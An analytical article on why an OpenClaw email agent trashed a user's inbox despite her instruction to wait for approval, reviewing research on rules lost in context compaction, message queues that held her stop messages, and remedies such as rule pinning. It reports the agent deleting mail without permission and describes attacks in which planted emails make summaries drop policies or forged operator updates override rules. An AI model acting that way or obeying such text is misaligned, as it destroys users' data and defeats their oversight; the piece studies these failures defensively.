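An agent that obeys a rule by not acting may also leave no trace of the rule in its history. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) considers this as a cause of the decay in long chats without compaction. A model that must include something in every reply keeps producing examples of the rule, while a model that must leave something out does not. But the paper attributes most of the decay to the growing amount of text competing with the rule for the model's attention.

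Rules seem more likely to survive compaction when the agent repeats them. Wang and colleagues found that some coding agents restated a rule while working, which put it back into the recent history. If Yue's agent had stopped after every page of mail to ask for approval, its questions would have done the same. An agent that read the whole inbox before suggesting anything would have left no such reminders.

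### Summaries that change a rule

Pi's summaries reword the user's messages, which can change their meaning. Woolford and Suzuki continued a real Pi coding session many times from a point just before its first compaction. The agent had already settled on an approach, and it kept to that approach in all 15 runs without compaction but in only 13 of 35 runs with Pi's default summary. Every one of those summaries had turned an open question into a negative finding, which agents then treated as their own. This was a single session, but a summary in the inbox experiment made a similar error by turning a request for suggestions into a deletion job.

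A summary can add permission that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries by two small open models with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. At least 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained a false approval. When Chu replaced these approvals with neutral text, the number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set.

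In Chu's first set of tasks, most of the false approvals either treated permission to delete one record as permission to delete others or treated a pending request as approved. Such errors are rare, but a summary of Yue's session could have contained one if it described her permission to archive mail in other accounts as covering the new inbox too.

### How often compactors keep a rule

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, ConPACT, to measure retention on a larger scale. It uses 15 standing rules of five types. One is an approval rule, which tells the agent to show the user any command, message or change and wait for the go-ahead. The team added each rule to 50 long histories in each of three settings:

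- **Tool use:** about nine user messages and many tool calls.
- **Research:** one user request, followed by a long stretch of independent work.
- **Chat:** about 257 user messages, from well over a hundred conversations joined together.

In the standard test, the history was about 100,000 tokens long. The rule came at the end of the first user message, introduced by "For the rest of this session". GPT-5.4 again judged whether the rule was still there after compaction. These are the percentages of rules kept:

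| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important words) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
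| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average is 17%, which Wang and colleagues report as their main result. It describes their particular mix of compactors and settings rather than a typical agent. The average would be 6% without GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested on fewer but longer histories of 220,000 tokens.

Yue's session was probably closer to the tool-use and research settings than to the chat, since it had a few messages from her and a great deal of mail. With Pi's prompt in those two settings, GPT-5.4-mini kept most of the rules and gpt-oss-120b lost most of them. If Yue's agent ran on a model that summarizes as well as GPT-5.4-mini, her rule had a good chance of surviving the first compaction, which makes her explanation less likely.

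ConPACT may overstate the loss because its rules have little to do with the histories around them. A rule about metric units is irrelevant to a programming session, so a model may be more likely to leave it out of the summary, whereas Yue's rule concerned the task the agent was doing. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 rules that people had written into GitHub issues, together with sessions in which agents worked on those issues. The language models still kept only 21% to 29% of them. Rules were also lost when a model summarized its own sessions, which most compactors did not do. In the research setting, gpt-oss-120b had produced the sessions itself and kept only 8.4% of the rules.

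### Position, length and wording

A rule near the end of the history is much more likely to survive. Wang and colleagues measured this in the tool-use setting with gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt:

| Position of the rule | Kept, 50,000-token history | Kept, 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

They attribute the pattern to the rule's distance from the instruction to summarize. That instruction comes after the history, so an early rule is farther from it than a late one. The last row supports this. Doubling the history hardly affected a rule in the last message, even though twice as much material had to fit into a summary of about the same length.

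Yue's rule came partway through her session, and the mail from her real inbox came after it. If, for example, the earlier work had used 50,000 tokens and compaction began at 180,000, the rule would have been about 130,000 tokens from the end of the context, farther than in any of these tests with gpt-oss-120b.

Lack of space can also remove a rule. When Chen tightened the limit on the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. However, 15 words are barely enough to describe the task. ConPACT's summaries averaged 350 to 860 tokens, even for 100,000-token histories. That leaves room for a rule of a dozen words, so lack of space alone would not explain the loss of Yue's.

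Repeating the rule helps up to a point. In the chat setting, retention rose quickly as Wang and colleagues increased repetitions from one to ten, and leveled off at about 30. Repetition can also help because OpenClaw keeps the last 20,000 tokens word for word. At 340 tokens per email, that is about 59 emails, so a user who repeated the rule every 50 emails would nearly always have a copy outside the summary, but having to do this would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

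Emphatic wording made a modest difference. In the tool-use setting with Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of plainly worded rules. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised that to 36%, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised it to 38%, and using both raised it to 37%. Yue's sentence had neither phrase, but the model still dropped more than 60% of rules with the best wording.

The type of rule mattered too. Language models tended to keep preferences, such as using metric units, more often than rules about how to carry out a task. They sometimes dropped rules about actions, which include the approval rule, as often as those task rules. Wang and colleagues report results only by type, so there is no separate retention figure for the approval rule, and their action rules also include the opposite instruction, never to ask for confirmation.

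### The model and its prompt

In Chen's tests, none of the seven models broke the workplace policy when the full history was in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs overall. The rate varied widely by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Without any policy, the agents took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so on average even a compacted policy had some effect. DeepSeek took it more often after compaction (59%) than with no policy (37%). With only 27 runs in each condition, chance could explain that difference.

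To separate the writing of the summary from the later decision, Chen had three models summarize for themselves and for one another. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, out of 15 for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke the policy when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the policy in about half the runs when DeepSeek or Claude wrote the summary. Its good record therefore came largely from its summaries. This fits Chen's direct test, in which GLM broke the policy only when the summary left the policy out. GLM also followed the policy throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, though that is far too short to rule out the effects of a very long context.

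The table shows that both the summarizing model and the agent matter, although Chen concludes that only the summarizing model drives the failure. When acting on DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the policy in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in 5. OpenClaw used one model for both jobs by default, so Yue's choice of model would have affected both the chance of losing the rule and what the agent did without it.

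The compaction prompt can matter as much as the model. In ConPACT's research setting, switching from Anthropic's prompt to Pi's raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention from 26% to 98%. In the chat setting, the same switch lowered it from 28% to 7%, so including a heading for constraints in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will fill it in correctly.

Wang and colleagues also added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3, so both models still lost most of the rules.

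### Repeated compaction

A large enough inbox triggers compaction more than once, and each compaction could drop the rule. If Yue's agent had read 3,000 full emails with a 200,000-token window, OpenClaw would have compacted the history about six times.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project rules in an 88-turn chat and compacted it repeatedly. The summaries kept 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

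Salle and colleagues studied much longer programming runs with three rules against cheating. The summaries kept 69% of the rules at the first compaction, 36% by the tenth and 12% by the thirtieth. The loss slowed after the first compaction. If each one had lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first did, less than 3% would have been left by the tenth. One possible reason is that a rule already in the summary is easier to copy into the next one. The average also combines models with very different results, since Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all of them.

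### Rules that training reinforces

Losing a rule does more harm when the model has no other reason to follow it. Chen compared five local rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders and a $100 spending limit, with four widely taught safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. Compaction raised violations of the local rules by 50 percentage points and violations of the safety norms by 6.

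Models learn in training to refuse many dangerous requests, so they may refuse even when the summary has dropped the rule. This gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that summaries keep safety norms more often. Violations of a ban on destructive commands against a live database still rose by 14 points, so any protection from training was incomplete.

Yue's approval rule was much more like a local rule. Email assistants normally move old newsletters to the trash, and only her instruction made it wrong to do so without asking. Without that instruction, the model's training would have given it little reason to stop.

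### Losses in real coding sessions

Standard benchmarks can easily miss this problem, since task scores barely moved for two of the models that Salle and colleagues tested. When the team scored every rule-breaking run as zero, scores fell as the number of compactions grew. But runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave agents more time to break a rule.

People who work with an agent often add instructions as they go, and those instructions may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues therefore took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, each with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 269 user instructions that still applied and checked whether the next summary preserved them. Overall, the summaries kept 81%, but the losses were uneven:

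- **Features to build:** 6.2% lost (6 of 96).
- **How to work:** 35.9% lost (14 of 39).
- **What not to change or do:** 36.8% lost.

The summaries dropped the last two kinds about six times as often as feature requests. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the drop rate is about 23% to 52% for instructions on how to work and about 3% to 13% for feature requests.

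Yue's sentence included both kinds of instruction. "Suggest what you would archive or delete" described the result she wanted, and "don't action until I tell you to" described how the agent should work. Salle and colleagues give pausing for review between phases of a job as an example of the second kind. A summary could therefore easily have kept the first half of her sentence and dropped the second.

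### Why the retention figures differ

The studies give very different figures for how many rules survive a first compaction:

| Test | History | Summary | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ConPACT | Mostly 100,000 tokens, unrelated to the rule | Eight compactors, mostly using open models | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 100,000 tokens, mostly email | gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 25% |
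| Chen | Short office tasks | Tight word limit | 22% |
| Salle and colleagues, programming | At least 160,000 tokens | Three leading models | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Coding with a user | Claude Code | 81% |
| Zahn and Chana | 88-turn chat | One-ninth of the original length | 91% |

Some of the spread comes from how short the summaries were. Chen deliberately kept them very short, while Zahn and Chana allowed one-ninth of the original length. ConPACT's 100,000-token histories shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Salle and colleagues also used stronger models than most of those in ConPACT, and many of the instructions in their real sessions were feature requests, which a summary of the task would naturally include.

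The studies also used different standards for whether a rule survived. Wang and colleagues counted a rule only if the summary stated it as an instruction. For the real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues also accepted a rule that the summary clearly implied. When they repeated that check with GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of lost instructions rose from 19% to 24.5%. Chen compared several judges, and any two of them agreed on only 62% to 83% of cases. One judge marked the rule as missing from every summary.

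Differences in judging of this size can't explain a gap between 17% and 81%, so much of it must come from the models, histories and rules. The closest figures for a plainly worded approval rule stated before a long run of email are the 25% from the inbox experiment and the 64% of instructions on how to work that survived in real coding sessions. GPT-5.4-mini's results with Pi's prompt suggest that some models could do even better on a first compaction, but none of these results covers the later compactions that a very large inbox would cause.

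## What the lost instruction does not explain

Yue's account of compaction fits the deletions, but so do other explanations. Her workspace files may still have contained text encouraging the agent to act on its own. The agent may have applied her permission for other accounts to the new inbox, or broken the approval rule while the rule was still in its context. The loss of an older instruction also can't explain why her attempts to stop the agent failed, because those messages were new.

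### Leftover instructions to be proactive

Yue had deleted the instructions to be proactive that she could find in the agent's "md files" before the incident. When a user blamed those instructions, she said so and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet," according to Windows Central.

CoClaw lists Windows Central among its sources but still says that Yue encouraged the agent to be proactive. It also says she told the agent to keep mail older than two weeks, an instruction that appears in none of the posts the press quoted.

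She could easily have missed something, because OpenClaw's default files encourage initiative in several places. In the copy that Lazyb0x captured in March, AGENTS.md lists files to read at the start of a session, followed by "Don't ask permission. Just do it." Further down, a section on heartbeats, the messages OpenClaw sends the agent on a timer so that it can do background work, has "Be Proactive!" in its heading. SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, includes the instruction "Be resourceful before asking."

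The February template was probably much the same as the January and March versions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026) included the lines "Don't ask permission. Just do it." on 6 January and still had them in March. The blog post *20260214 openclaw exploration* (jerrysmd, 2026) reproduced the template eight days before the incident, and its copy opens with the same words as the other two versions.

None of these lines gives permission to delete mail. "Just do it" refers to reading files. The heartbeat instructions tell the agent to check for urgent unread email, and the work it may do without asking is limited to things like organizing its notes and updating documentation. The same files tell the agent to ask when in doubt. OpenClaw's fixed system prompt, which Yue could not have changed by editing workspace files, told the model to "pause and ask" if instructions conflicted.

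OpenClaw put the workspace files into the context for every call, so unless Yue had since changed them, the same leftover text was present when the agent worked on the toy inbox, where she reported weeks of success. If that text had been enough to override the approval rule, the agent should have acted without permission then too.

The remaining text could still have influenced what the agent did once the rule was gone. In the inbox experiment, losing the rule didn't always lead to deletions, and general encouragement to act might make deletions more likely. Wang and colleagues used the same system prompt throughout, so their results can't show how much more likely.

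OpenClaw has since changed the line that came closest to protecting Yue's mail. As late as July, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* barred the agent from running destructive commands without asking. By October, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* required confirmation only for destructive or irreversible actions "the user didn't ask for". If a summary turns a request for suggestions into a deletion job, as one did in the inbox experiment, the new line may not apply, because the context then describes deletion as the user's request.

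### Permission for other accounts

Tom's Hardware reported that the agent was already archiving mail in other accounts when Yue wrote "check this inbox too", and the word "too" suggests the same. The agent may have treated the new inbox as the next item in a job she had already approved.

In that case, we would expect the agent to reuse its earlier methods, and the screenshots are consistent with this. Willison describes commands that set a variable called ACCT to an email address. An agent that works this way can run the same search or loop on another account by changing one value.

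One of the commands also exempts mail on "my keep list", so the agent had apparently done some sorting before it began to delete. If that list covered Yue's real inbox, the agent had prepared most of what she asked for but didn't show it to her. If the list came from the other accounts, the agent was applying decisions from one job to another. Yue redacted the addresses, so outsiders can't tell where the list came from, or whether every visible command targeted her real inbox.

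The weak point of this explanation is that Yue had reportedly approved archiving, while the agent also moved mail to the trash. If the explanation is right, the agent extended her permission to a different action as well as a different inbox. Chu found similar errors in summaries, but they were rare.

Yue has not said whether she ever used the toy inbox alongside a job she had approved. If she didn't, permission carried over from an approved job would explain the difference between the two inboxes about as well as compaction does. The agent could have made that mistake without compaction, within minutes of her request and with the approval rule still in its context.

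### Breaking a rule that is still in the context

Models sometimes follow a rule less reliably as a conversation grows, even when the rule is still in the context. Yeran Gamage, a security researcher, measured this in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Each of 12 models worked through a scripted session about a faulty web application. The model read a policy file with eight formatting rules at the second turn. Three rules required something in every reply, and five forbade something. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

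The clearest decline was in Mistral Large 3. These are the percentages of its reports that followed each rule, with 30 trials at each point:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 53 |
| No headers | 100 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 97 |
| Never use "however" | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 |
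| End with an audit tag | 100 | 100 |

The results only partly support Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions weaken while requirements hold. Most of the decline in Mistral's reports came from two of the five prohibitions. Qwen 3.5 also followed the ban on bullet points less and less, but it left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every stage measured. Gemma 4 broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. The other eight models have no results for individual rules.

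The sessions never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, far fewer than Yue's agent would have needed to reach compaction with a 200,000-token window. Across all the trials, failures correlated more closely with the amount of text than with the number of turns. An inbox adds a lot of text in few turns, so if approval rules weaken in the same way, Yue's instruction could have lost much of its influence well before any compaction.

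It is doubtful that they do. A long report gives a model dozens of chances to use a bullet point, and a single bullet counts as a failure. Using bullet points is also a strong habit, whereas trashing someone's mail requires a deliberate tool call. Gamage argues that security rules have the same structure as these formatting rules but did not test any security rules. The design also can't rule out that a model that has used bullet points once keeps using them because it copies its own earlier replies.

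The inbox experiment tested an approval rule over much longer histories, and the agent never broke it before compaction. This is better evidence about Yue's case than the formatting results, but it comes from one model. After compaction, that model deleted mail in 13% of sessions even when the user had restated the rule, so having a rule in the context doesn't guarantee compliance. It is still unknown whether an approval rule grows weaker with distance.

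### The agent's apology as evidence

After the incident, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to take action. Landymore reports that it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This appears to contradict her explanation, because an agent can't remember a rule that compaction has removed.

Yue's question restated the rule, which put it back in the model's context even if an earlier summary had left it out. A model could have generated the same affirmative reply from the question alone, without any trace of the original instruction.

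The agent could also have looked the rule up, since the system prompt includes an instruction to search its notes before answering such a question. In Lazyb0x's copy, the search can include session transcripts. If OpenClaw's memory flush had saved the rule to a notes file, or if Yue had turned on transcript search, the agent could have found the rule while it was deleting mail, even though the rule was missing from its context.

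The wording of the apology doesn't settle the matter. The agent admitted to acting "without showing you the plan first or getting your OK", which paraphrases the rule in Yue's original message. An exact quotation of wording she hadn't repeated would have shown that the agent had access to that message, but not when it gained access.

A model's account of why it did something is weak evidence. The model that wrote the apology could draw only on the text in its context at that point, and it produced a plausible reply to an upset user. "I violated it" may describe a rule that the agent had and broke, or the model may have based the phrase on Yue's complaint and a record of trashed mail. For the same reason, an apology that blamed compaction would not have confirmed Yue's explanation.

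The session log and the workspace files would be much better evidence. Each explanation predicts something different about the text in the agent's context just before the first unapproved deletion:

| Explanation | What the context should contain |
|---|---|
| Compaction lost the rule | A summary without the approval rule, and no other copy of it |
| Leftover instructions | Text that encourages the agent to act without asking |
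| Permission carried over | The archiving job, described as if it covered the new inbox |
| Rule present but not followed | The approval rule, intact |

More than one explanation in the table could be true. For example, a summary might have dropped the rule and merged the two jobs, and leftover text might then have made the agent less likely to ask.

The screenshots offer one small piece of evidence for compaction. They show the agent's commands in the chat, and according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, most messages about tool calls appear only when the user has turned on verbose mode or a similar setting. Verbose mode also made OpenClaw announce each completed compaction. If Yue was using it, she may have seen such a notice, which would explain how she knew that compaction had happened, although the notice would not have shown her what the summary left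 out.

The software may also have been at fault. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, advises users to run version 2026.2.23 or later because the project fixed several compaction bugs in late February. The guide doesn't describe the bugs or connect them to Yue's session, but she was probably using an earlier version.

### Why the stop messages failed

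Compaction probably doesn't explain why Yue's four messages failed, because OpenClaw did not summarize the most recent part of the history. The way OpenClaw handled incoming messages suggests that the model never received hers, although VelvetShark, like many other accounts, writes that the agent was "ignoring her stop commands".

OpenClaw allowed only one active run per session, a run being all the work the agent does in response to a message. What happened to messages that arrived during a run depended on a setting called the queue mode. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in a project derived from it, describes the main options as of 16 January:

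- **Collect:** hold new messages until the run ends, then give them all to the model together.
- **Followup:** hold new messages until the run ends, then start another turn.
- **Steer:** insert a new message into the current run after the tool call in progress, and cancel the remaining calls.
- **Interrupt:** abort the run and start on the newest message.

Collect was the default queue mode. Clawdbot's *Command Queue* (2026), written under OpenClaw's earlier name, lists it as the default on 3 January, and so does OpenClaw Optimization's *streaming and queue mode*, a user's notes from around mid-March. Yue's agent was therefore very likely in collect mode unless she had changed the setting.

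In collect mode, Yue's "What's going on?" would have waited until the agent finished clearing the inbox. The screenshots fit this well, since the agent neither answered the question nor reacted to anything she wrote afterwards. In steer mode, the model would have received the question after its current command and would probably have replied. In chat apps that supported it, OpenClaw turned on the typing indicator as soon as a message entered the queue, which a user could easily have taken to mean that the agent was about to respond.

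OpenClaw held the queue of waiting messages in its own process's memory, so Yue probably discarded them when she killed everything on the Mac mini. The model may never have read them.

The queue is also relevant to the idea that permission carried over from the other accounts. If Yue sent "check this inbox too" during an archiving run, the message would have waited for that run to end. The agent would then have started on her real inbox directly after a long series of archiving commands she had approved.

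### The words that would have worked

Users could stop an OpenClaw run from the chat. Before a message reached the queue, the software compared it with a short list of stop words. If the message matched, OpenClaw aborted the run and cleared the queue without involving the model. Tom's Hardware reported that several people later told Yue a plain "stop" was built into the program.

Her messages didn't work because OpenClaw required the whole message to match a stop command. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change the developers made just after the incident, includes the old list of stop words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The command "/stop" also worked. The software ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces, but "STOP OPENCLAW" failed because of its second word, and even an exclamation mark after "stop" would have prevented a match.

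Version 2026.2.24 extended the list. According to OpenClaw's release notes, the additions included "stop openclaw", "please stop" and equivalents in several other languages, and the software now ignored punctuation at the end. This is how each version would have treated Yue's messages:

| Time | Message | Old list | 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No match | No match |
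| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Stops the run |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Stops the run |

The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported the release on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. Neither the code change nor the release notes name her, but the developers almost certainly worked from her screenshot. "Stop don't do anything" is too odd a phrase for them to have chosen independently, and the notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as their example of punctuation. The developers' first version still treated "do not do that" as an ordinary message, but they added it as a stop phrase before the release.

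With the new list, Yue could have stopped the run from her phone at 6:01. This is strong evidence that her messages failed because of a different fault from the one that started the deletions. The agent would not have received them even if its summary had been perfect. It would still have stopped without the approval rule if she had typed only "stop".

A message still has to match an entry on the new list in full, presumably so that an ordinary sentence containing "stop" doesn't end a run by accident. "Stop deleting my email" would therefore not have matched. Aborting a run may also leave some commands running. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, users have to end background processes separately, by asking the agent to kill them. If the agent had started the loop mentioned in the screenshots as a background process, a recognized stop message might not have ended it, and Yue would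 still have had to run to the Mac mini.

OpenClaw has since made steer the default, so a question like "What's going on?" now normally reaches the model during a run. Unlike a stop phrase, though, a message sent this way depends on the model to comply. It also doesn't interrupt a tool call that is already running, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. If a single command loops through hundreds of emails, the model may not read the user's objection until the loop has finished.

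## Where an approval rule can be kept so that it holds

Yue stated her approval rule only in the chat, the weakest place for it. In February 2026 OpenClaw already had two stronger options: the workspace files, which it adds to the context with every model call, and a setting that blocks terminal commands until a person approves them. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been stronger still, because it doesn't depend on the agent having any instruction.

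### In the chat

Firmer wording and repetition make a summary more likely to include a rule, but many summaries still omit it. A reminder helps most just after a compaction. In the inbox experiment, a reminder at that point cut the number of sessions with a deletion from 30 to 13 in 100. Yue could hardly have used this method, because she would have had to notice the compaction, and in OpenClaw's default queue mode her reminder would have waited until the agent had finished with the inbox.

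Commenters also suggested a larger context window, which Tom's Hardware thought might only hide the problem. A million-token window holds about 2,900 full emails before compaction starts, so many inboxes would never trigger it. The rule would then stay in the context, but far back, with more and more email after it.

Wang and colleagues measured how well models follow a rule in that position. They put one of their 15 standing rules at the start of a 100,000-token history, left the history uncompacted, and asked a question with two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. They also asked it with no rule in the history, and with the rule placed after a summary of the history. These are the percentages of answers that complied:

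| Model | No rule | Rule at the start of the full history | Rule after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 99.4 |

For the two smaller models, a rule at the start made almost no difference, even though it was still there. In another test, gpt-oss-120b wrote its own replies and tool calls for six of the rules, including an approval rule. It complied 73% of the time when the rule was at the start of the full history and 99.7% of the time when the rule came after the summary.

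These rules had little to do with the histories around them, and the agent in the inbox experiment never broke its rule before compaction, so agents may follow a rule about the current task more reliably. Still, a larger window alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, because all three models did far better with a short context and the rule near the end than with a long context and the rule at the start.

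### In a workspace file

After the incident, Yue's agent wrote the approval rule into MEMORY.md, which Tom's Hardware counted among the safeguards that survive compaction.

One of Chen's experiments seems to contradict that. Chen gave three models the same five workplace rules in different parts of the context and then compacted the history. Compaction raised violations by these amounts:

- **User message:** 50 percentage points.
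- **Memory entry:** 45 points.
- **Tool output:** 33 points.
- **System message:** 0 points.

The memory entry did nearly as badly as the user message because compaction summarized both as part of the history. Compaction did not change the system message. Saving a rule to memory therefore helps only if the software reloads the saved text after compaction.

VelvetShark explains that OpenClaw reloads MEMORY.md from disk, as it does the other workspace files. Despite the file's name, a rule kept there is therefore closer to Chen's system message than to the memory entry.

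The files differ in where they load. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), from 12 January, limits MEMORY.md to the user's main private session. OpenClaw also leaves it out when the main agent starts an isolated sub-agent (a helper that does part of a job in its own session), according to *openclaw context engineering*. AGENTS.md has a further advantage, because OpenClaw came to repeat parts of it after each compaction:

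| File | Main session | Isolated sub-agent | Repeated after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Every call | Yes | Two sections by default |
| MEMORY.md | Every call | No | No |
| Daily notes | Agent reads them at the start | No | No |

The code for this repetition is in efe-arv and jalehman's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, a change to OpenClaw that lets users choose which sections it repeats after compaction. The defaults are "Session Startup", which holds the startup steps, and "Red Lines", which holds the safety rules. OpenClaw adds up to 3,000 characters of these sections after the summary, with a warning that the summary is only a hint. Wang and colleagues measured nearly perfect compliance in this position.

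"Red Lines" was therefore the best place in OpenClaw for a written approval rule, at least once this feature existed. The change came after the incident but modified an existing feature, and it's unclear whether Yue's version had that feature.

Automatic reloading can also create a security hole. OpenClaw's *fix(security): remove post-compaction audit injection message* removed another message, which had told agents after each compaction to read a file that standard workspaces don't contain. An attacker who created that file could have given the agent instructions after every compaction.

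A rule in a workspace file could still have failed Yue in several ways. She gave her instruction in passing, for one inbox, and few people would open a settings file for that. OpenClaw Optimization's *Workspace Files & Bootstrap Context* warns that OpenClaw can also silently cut files that are too long. The agent can rewrite its own rules, too. OpenClaw's July template for AGENTS.md tells it to edit MEMORY.md freely and to remove outdated entries every few days, and a rule about an inbox it finished last week could easily look outdated.

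The model may also fail to follow a rule that loads correctly. Yue's agent did so if her AGENTS.md still had the standard line about destructive commands.

### Around the summary

Software can also protect a rule from compaction without the user's help, most simply by choosing more carefully which messages to compact. Chen compared four methods and found violation rates of 38% for keeping only recent messages, 36% for a layered summary, 26% for an ordinary summary and 0% for a method that always kept the oldest turn. The last method would not have kept Yue's rule, because she stated it partway through a session that had begun with other accounts.

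Keeping every user message would have preserved Yue's instruction. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes an optional history limit in the company's agent software that drops old messages but never the user's. This suits a session like Yue's, in which the user types little and the mail takes up most of the context. It would work less well for someone who pastes long documents into the chat.

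In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the software stores only the rules outside the history, adds them word for word after each compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. Ordinary compaction had led to violations in 30% of runs across seven models. With pinning, there were none in 189 runs, and each compaction added about 47 tokens.

A pinned rule could make agents too cautious, so Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these requests when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was somewhere in the full history. Chen suggests that a clearly stated rule helps the agent distinguish what it may do from what it may not.

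Pinning also protects against emails written to make the summarizing model leave out old policies, which anyone can send. Chen planted text of this kind in several wordings. The most effective wording for each model led to violations in 65% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% with GLM-5.1 and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With pinning, a simpler version of the attack led to violations in 0% of runs, because the rule no longer depended on the summary.

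Violations rose from 0% to 17% when Chen added a recent message that posed as an update from the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules. Labeling the rules as impossible to override in conversation only reduced that to 10%. An approval rule is particularly vulnerable to this kind of forgery because the real approval also arrives as text, so the model has to distinguish Yue's approval from an email that claims she has given it.

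Software has to recognize a rule before it can pin it. Chen's method needs a rule it can quote, but Yue's was the second half of a request. Wang and colleagues built an extractor to recognize rules. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each new user message and the agent's previous message, in case the user refers back to it. The model adds any standing rule it finds to a list, which the software puts after the summary at each compaction.

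The extractor did well in all three settings of the ConPACT benchmark. These are percentages averaged over the compactors:

| Setting | Kept by the summary | Kept by the extractor | Compliance, summary only | Compliance with the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

With only the summary, compliance was close to the 50% that random answers would give. The extra work took little time, from 0.03 seconds for a research history with one user message to about 13 seconds for a chat with 257 user messages.

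Yue's rule would have been a harder case than these. The extractor did worst on rules about actions, like hers, keeping 88% of them on average. The benchmark's standard wording also marked each rule as lasting, and Yue's wording did not. The extractor is prompted to skip instructions that concern only the current task and to discard anything uncertain. It has to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several messages later. Yue attached "Don't action until I tell you to" to a request about one inbox, so it could fail that test. Wang and colleagues did not report trying the extractor on their own inbox experiment.

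Even a perfect extractor would leave the last step to the model, and a restated rule did not always stop the agent in the inbox experiment. Long jobs make this worse. Suppose a model follows the rule at 99.9% of its steps and each step is independent. Over 300 steps, the chance of at least one unapproved action is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Real steps aren't independent, and most give no reason to delete anything. But a compliance rate that looks excellent for a single answer can be too low for an agent that works through thousands of emails.

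### Checks outside the model

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for rules that depend on a model's cooperation. One example is OpenClaw's SOUL.md, where users may write hard limits that are only prompts. Baracaldo, a security researcher at IBM and one of Wang's co-authors, accepts such text as guidance but considers it a mistake to rely on it for a rule that ordinary software could enforce.

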